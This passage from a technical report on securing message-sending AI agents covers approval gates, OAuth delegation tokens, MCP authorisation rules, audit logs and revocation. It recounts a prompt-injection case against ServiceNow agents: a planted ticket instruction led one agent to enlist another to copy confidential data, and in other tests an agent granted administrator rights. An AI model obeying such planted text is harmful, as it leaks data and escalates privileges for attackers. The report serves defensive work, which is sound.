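A gate in the runtime is more reliable than instructing the model to ask. The runtime holds every call that would delete or send something until it has a record of the owner's approval, even if the model doesn't ask for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction between instructions, which can guide an agent's behaviour, and independent controls, which contain it.

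Millstone and colleagues list what such a gate needs. The request for approval must go through a channel that the agent can't read or forge. The runtime must store the complete call and apply the approval only to that version. If no one responds by a deadline, the runtime must treat the call as refused. It must send an approved call only once.

These details matter for the assistant. If the owner approved posts by replying to an email, an agent with access to her mailbox might be able to write the reply itself. If the runtime stored only the tool's name, the model could change the text after she approved it. Millstone and colleagues say their company's production system handles approvals this way, but their experiment didn't include human approval.

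### What the owner needs to see

OpenAI's guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, and not just the name of a familiar service. A button marked "Allow team chat?" would tell the owner almost nothing. For a post, the runtime could show something like this:

```
Post in:      Budget team (7 people, 1 outside the company)
Sent as:      Calendar Assistant
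Text:         Out Friday morning for my oncology follow-up.
Attachments:  none
Links:        none
Based on:     your calendar, Friday 10:00
```

For a message to one person, the runtime should show the user the recipient's name and full address or number, all the text, and the real destination of every link. It should also let the user open each attachment. In the WhatsApp and Copilot Cowork attacks described earlier, the display left out or hid the stolen data, so even careful users could have missed it. Ordinary software should create the display from the stored call, because a misled model could describe a harmful message as harmless.

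Approval works better for messages than for many other actions. Most messages are short, and the owner can judge them without technical knowledge, whereas someone approving a database command may not understand what it will do. A post about Friday can also usually wait an hour until the owner is free.

The user is a less useful reviewer when she doesn't know the facts. She can't confirm from an approval box that her flight has moved to 7:15, so she would have to open the airline's email or check its website. She also can't judge an attached spreadsheet from its file name.

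Approval comes too late to stop the agent from reading private data. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A reviewer can stop a reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them in another way. The owner still benefits from filtering the calendar, even if every post needs her approval.

### How often to ask

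People pay less attention when they have to approve too many requests. Willison quotes a warning about this "user fatigue" from the CaMeL paper, and notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag. Meta also mentions users who confirm warnings without thinking.

There is little evidence on how often people approve messages they should have refused. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier doesn't separate good requests from bad ones. None of the tests of CaMeL or of Millstone and colleagues' system included a person who had to approve hundreds of messages over several weeks.

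Asking the owner to approve fewer messages can make harmful ones a larger share of those she reviews. Suppose the assistant writes 20 messages a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If the owner has to approve them all, she will see one harmful message every 50 days, among 999 good ones. If the runtime instead asks her about only one message a day, and its selection includes every harmful one, she will still see one harmful message every 50 days, but among only 49 good ones.

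Labels can help the runtime select which messages need approval. It could send flight times to the owner's phone without asking, but ask her before a post uses her calendar or an email goes to a new address. CaMeL similarly asks about unknown recipients but not approved ones. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of approval requests rises. If the owner approves the same kind of post every Monday, she could permanently allow it with fixed wording.

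These rules can still miss a harmful message that looks routine. A post that cancels Thursday's meeting goes to the usual channel and may contain nothing private, so none of the rules would trigger a request for approval. The owner could require approval for all cancellations, but the runtime would then have to detect a cancellation in ordinary text. Giving the assistant a separate tool for cancelling meetings and limiting its other chat tool to fixed templates would be more reliable.

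## Delegation, records and revocation

Suppose the assistant posts that Thursday's budget meeting is cancelled when it isn't, and no rule catches the post. The owner then has to find out what sent it and prevent another one. How much she can learn from the chat service's log depends partly on whose identity the credential carries.

### The same message sent two ways

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for a program to use a person's rights. Under impersonation, the program is indistinguishable from the person to the service. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the program is acting for the person.

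Suppose the chat service accepts tokens that follow this standard. The assistant could send the false post with either of these, shown here in simplified form:

```
Impersonation
  Subject:   owner@example.com
  Audience:  chat.example.com
  Scope:     post messages

Delegation
  Subject:   owner@example.com
  Actor:     assistant@example.com
  Audience:  chat.example.com
  Scope:     post messages
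```

The subject is the person whose rights the token carries, and the audience is the service that should accept it. The server that issues the token normally signs it, so the assistant can't change the names. If the chat service logs these fields, the two logs answer different questions:

| Question about the false post | Log under impersonation | Log under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights allowed it? | The owner's | The owner's |
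| Did the owner or her assistant send it? | Unclear | Someone used the assistant's token |
| Did the owner ask for it? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Whose text prompted it? | Unclear | Unclear |

Under delegation, the company can also block the assistant without blocking the owner, by refusing tokens that name the assistant as the actor.

The difference is smaller in some systems, because a token can also identify the software that requested it and the issuing server may have its own record of the request. Delegation doesn't prove that the assistant sent the message, because a thief who copied a bearer token would appear in the log as the assistant.

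The owner's existing webhook does neither. It posts under an app's name and doesn't identify anyone the app is acting for.

### Recording both parties

OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits its next request. Suppose the assistant uses a remote connector to post in the chat:

1. The connector receives a token that names the owner as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
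2. The connector sends this token to the server that issues tokens, with a second token that identifies the connector itself. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the scopes it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the connector may act for the owner. The owner's token can name a party that may do so.
4. The server issues a new token for the chat service. The connector is now the actor, and the token lists the assistant as an earlier actor.
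5. The connector posts the message, and the chat service can log all three names.

In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts only a minute. It can also have fewer permissions than the original.

Support for token exchange doesn't guarantee a record like this. If the connector doesn't send the second token, the result is impersonation. Even if it does, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties. The chat service must also ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so it can't block the post based on the assistant's name, though the name still helps an investigator.

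The issuing server should also verify which program is requesting a token exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who has stolen one token could exchange it for others.

Token exchange was not designed specifically for AI agents, and engineers are still working out how to apply it to them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, or to show what kind of entity an actor is. A chat service might therefore be unable to tell from a token whether the actor is an employee or an agent. The document is an early draft by one author, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. Surapani and colleagues describe another draft, AIMS, which treats agents as software with delegated authority and calls for preserving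 the user's context for authorisation and audit. Messaging services are not required to follow either draft.

### What MCP requires of connectors

According to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, the July 2026 version of the MCP specification was still current in September. The specification's authorisation rules cover connectors that the runtime reaches over the internet.

When the runtime requests a token, it must name the connector that the token is for. The connector must check that each token it receives was issued for it, and reject any that wasn't. If a calendar connector tried to use the assistant's token at the chat connector, the chat connector would reject it. The runtime must name the connector even if the issuing server doesn't support this, but the token may then not be tied to that connector.

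Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains the ban on passing the runtime's token to an outside service. Passing it on can bypass rate limits, request checks and monitoring. It also makes the records less reliable, because the connector can't tell its clients apart when they use tokens issued by the outside service.

The connector needs a separate token for the chat service, but these rules don't determine whose account that token is for. A connector could use its own account for all its customers. The chat service's log would then show the same sender for every message, and only the connector's log could show which customer's assistant was responsible.

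Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and the accompanying security guidance separate requirements from recommendations:

| Subject | Requirement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Using these rules | None, because authorisation is optional | Remote connectors that support authorisation should follow them |
| Tokens for other services | Connectors must not accept them or pass them on | None |
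| Tokens in web addresses | The runtime must not put them in the part after the question mark | None |
| Access tokens | The connector must reject expired ones | The issuing server should make them short-lived |
| Refresh tokens | The runtime must keep them secret and must not assume it will get one | A runtime that needs them should list them in its client metadata, the details it gives the issuing server about itself |
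| Scopes | The runtime must treat the scopes a connector asks for as needed for that request | The runtime should ask only for scopes it needs |

The rules on scopes can still let an agent's permissions grow. If a connector rejects a request because the token lacks a scope, the runtime should ask for a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This prevents one task from removing permissions that another needs. But an assistant that needed permission to send mail once in March may still be requesting it in October, so the owner should occasionally review the list of requested scopes.

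The July version also requires the runtime to check which server sent a login response, if the response identifies the server. This helps prevent an attack in which a malicious server gets the runtime to send it a code or token issued by a legitimate one. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the credentials identifying the runtime to one issuing server must not be reused with another.

None of this protects the owner's webhook if its connector runs on her own computer, where these rules don't apply.

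### When one agent enlists another

A token can list every agent that handled a task and still give the last one too much authority. The security company AppOmni found an example of excessive authority in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over work they can't do alone.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One could read and summarise support tickets, and another could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's.

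The ordinary user submitted a ticket with a planted instruction in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and called on the record agent. The record agent copied text from a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role, and he could also send data out by email.

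The agents were confused deputies because they ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. Three defaults also helped the attack: the available models supported handovers, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place on one team, and agents could find any newly published agent on their team.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed, and it clarified its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow can reasonably defend the feature itself, which is meant to hand work to specialised agents and which customers can restrict. But a customer who missed the email could still have the risky defaults. Costello argues that customers should have to turn the feature on.

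Surapani and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at every handover, so that an agent receives only what its part of the task needs. To categorise one ticket, an agent needs to read that ticket and perhaps set its category. If the record agent had received only those permissions, it couldn't have opened the confidential ticket or changed the description of the user's ticket. The planted instruction might still have led to a wrong category, but that is much less harmful.

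Another possible rule would limit the agents to the ticket author's permissions. This would also have blocked the copying, because the author couldn't read the confidential ticket. However, the runtime would have to identify whose text prompted each action, and a tool call doesn't reliably show that.

Better tokens alone would not have prevented the copying, because a delegation token naming the administrator and both agents could still have carried all of the administrator's permissions. A delegation token would have helped investigators afterwards, since they might conclude from an impersonation log that the administrator had copied the ticket herself. Neither type of token would have identified the user who planted the instruction.

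AppOmni, which sells a tool for monitoring such agents, recommends putting powerful agents on separate teams and requiring a person to review any tool that changes records or sends email. The Hacker News (2025) also lists disabling a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without review. AppOmni says this setting is already off by default, so most customers only need to confirm that it is still off.

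Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, credentials that the holder can restrict before handing them over, for example by adding a recipient, a time limit or a maximum number of uses. With a macaroon, the owner's assistant could give another agent permission to post once in the budget channel before ten o'clock. But the chat service has to support these restrictions. With an ordinary webhook, the runtime has to enforce them.

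### Two logs to compare

The chat service's log can't show what the assistant read before it posted, so the runtime needs its own record. For the false cancellation, it might contain this:

```
Time:             Monday 09:14
Acting for:       the owner
Sent by:          Calendar Assistant, through the chat connector
Permission used:  post in Budget team
Text:             Thursday's budget meeting is cancelled.
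Model had read:   the owner's standing instruction
                  email from an outside address, 09:12
Check:            allowed as a routine post, owner not asked
Service reply:    accepted
```

The record lists everything the model had read because the runtime can't identify which text caused the tool call. In this case, the outside email is an obvious place to start looking.

Comparing the runtime's record with what the chat service delivered can help the owner work out what caused a suspicious post. If both contain the same post, the assistant was probably misled or made a mistake. If the post appears in the chat but not in the runtime's record, someone may have stolen the webhook address. If both have a message at 09:14 but the text differs, the connector may have changed it. These are only clues, since an intruder who controls the runtime could also alter its record. The owner should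 store the record where neither the agent nor its connectors can change it.

A Slack webhook doesn't return a message identifier, so the owner has to match posts by time and text, which gets tedious when there are 500 of them.

The log can also leak information. It should never contain a credential, so software that records the web addresses it contacts has to mask the webhook's URL. If the assistant posts about the oncology appointment, the log keeps a copy even after the post is deleted. The owner could keep the full text for a month and only the time, recipient and result after that.

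### Revoking access in order

If the assistant has sent messages it shouldn't have, its owner can take these steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** She should also stop any other agents it started and any timer that would restart it. It is better to suspend the agent than to delete it, because its memory and logs may show what happened.
2. **Revoke its access and refresh tokens.** If she revokes only the access token, the software may use the refresh token to get another. Some services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.
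3. **Replace keys that don't expire.** These include the webhook address and the Pushover token. She should disable the old ones and keep the new ones away from the assistant until she knows what went wrong.
4. **Cancel scheduled messages.** A service may already have accepted a message for delivery on Thursday morning. Stopping the agent won't remove it from the service's queue, and revoking the token may not either.
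5. **Review the sending log.** She should start from the last time she knows the assistant was working properly, since the first complaint may not be about the first bad message.
6. **Warn recipients.** The warning should identify the false messages and come through another channel, such as a phone call.

The order of the response steps sometimes needs to change. If someone has stolen a credential, the person responding should revoke it first, because stopping the agent doesn't prevent the thief from using it. If a false message asks the accounts department to pay a new bank account that afternoon, the person responding should phone the department before doing anything else.

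A user may need the agent's credential to clean up its messages. A Slack bot can delete its own posts, but not after the user revokes its token. Some services may also require the original credential to cancel a scheduled message. If the user has stopped the agent and sees no sign that the token was stolen, she can delete posts and cancel scheduled messages herself before revoking it.

An owner can revoke an agent's authority before anything goes wrong. Surapani and colleagues also list the end of a task, the removal of a tool, and a change of model or instructions as reasons to do so.

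### When the account is gone but the tokens still work

When an employee leaves, the company usually disables her account, but this doesn't necessarily stop her AI assistant. A credential that belongs to an app, like the Slack bot tokens described earlier, can keep working after the account of the person who installed the app is disabled.

Token exchange can also let access continue after someone revokes the original token. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange happens once and doesn't create a close link between the old token and the new one. Some systems cancel the new token when someone revokes the old one, but the standard doesn't make this a general rule. It also allows the issuing server to provide a refresh token when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped working.

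Suppose a connector exchanges the owner's token on Thursday and the company disables her account on Friday. If the new token lasts a minute and can't be renewed, the connector soon loses access. If the connector also received a refresh token, it might keep posting in her name for months, unless the issuing server checks her account at each renewal or someone revokes the refresh token separately.

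An organisation can't revoke credentials it doesn't know about. Surapani and colleagues call agents it hasn't registered "shadow agents". Such an agent may appear to other systems only as a generic key, with nothing to show who set it up. The researchers recommend an inventory of each agent's tools, data sources and sub-agents, and of the person accountable for it. They also warn that a burdensome registration process encourages people to avoid it.

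Even a complete inventory can become outdated while an agent is working. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that a permitted tool call can return a new credential, open an account or start another agent. Cancelling the original purchase may return the money but leave the credential working. They propose a broker that holds each new credential until software has checked what it permits. In tests on prepared cases, not cases from ordinary use, their rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

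If the owner's assistant can create webhooks, it may have made a second one for another channel. That one would keep working after the owner deleted the webhook she gave the assistant on the first day.
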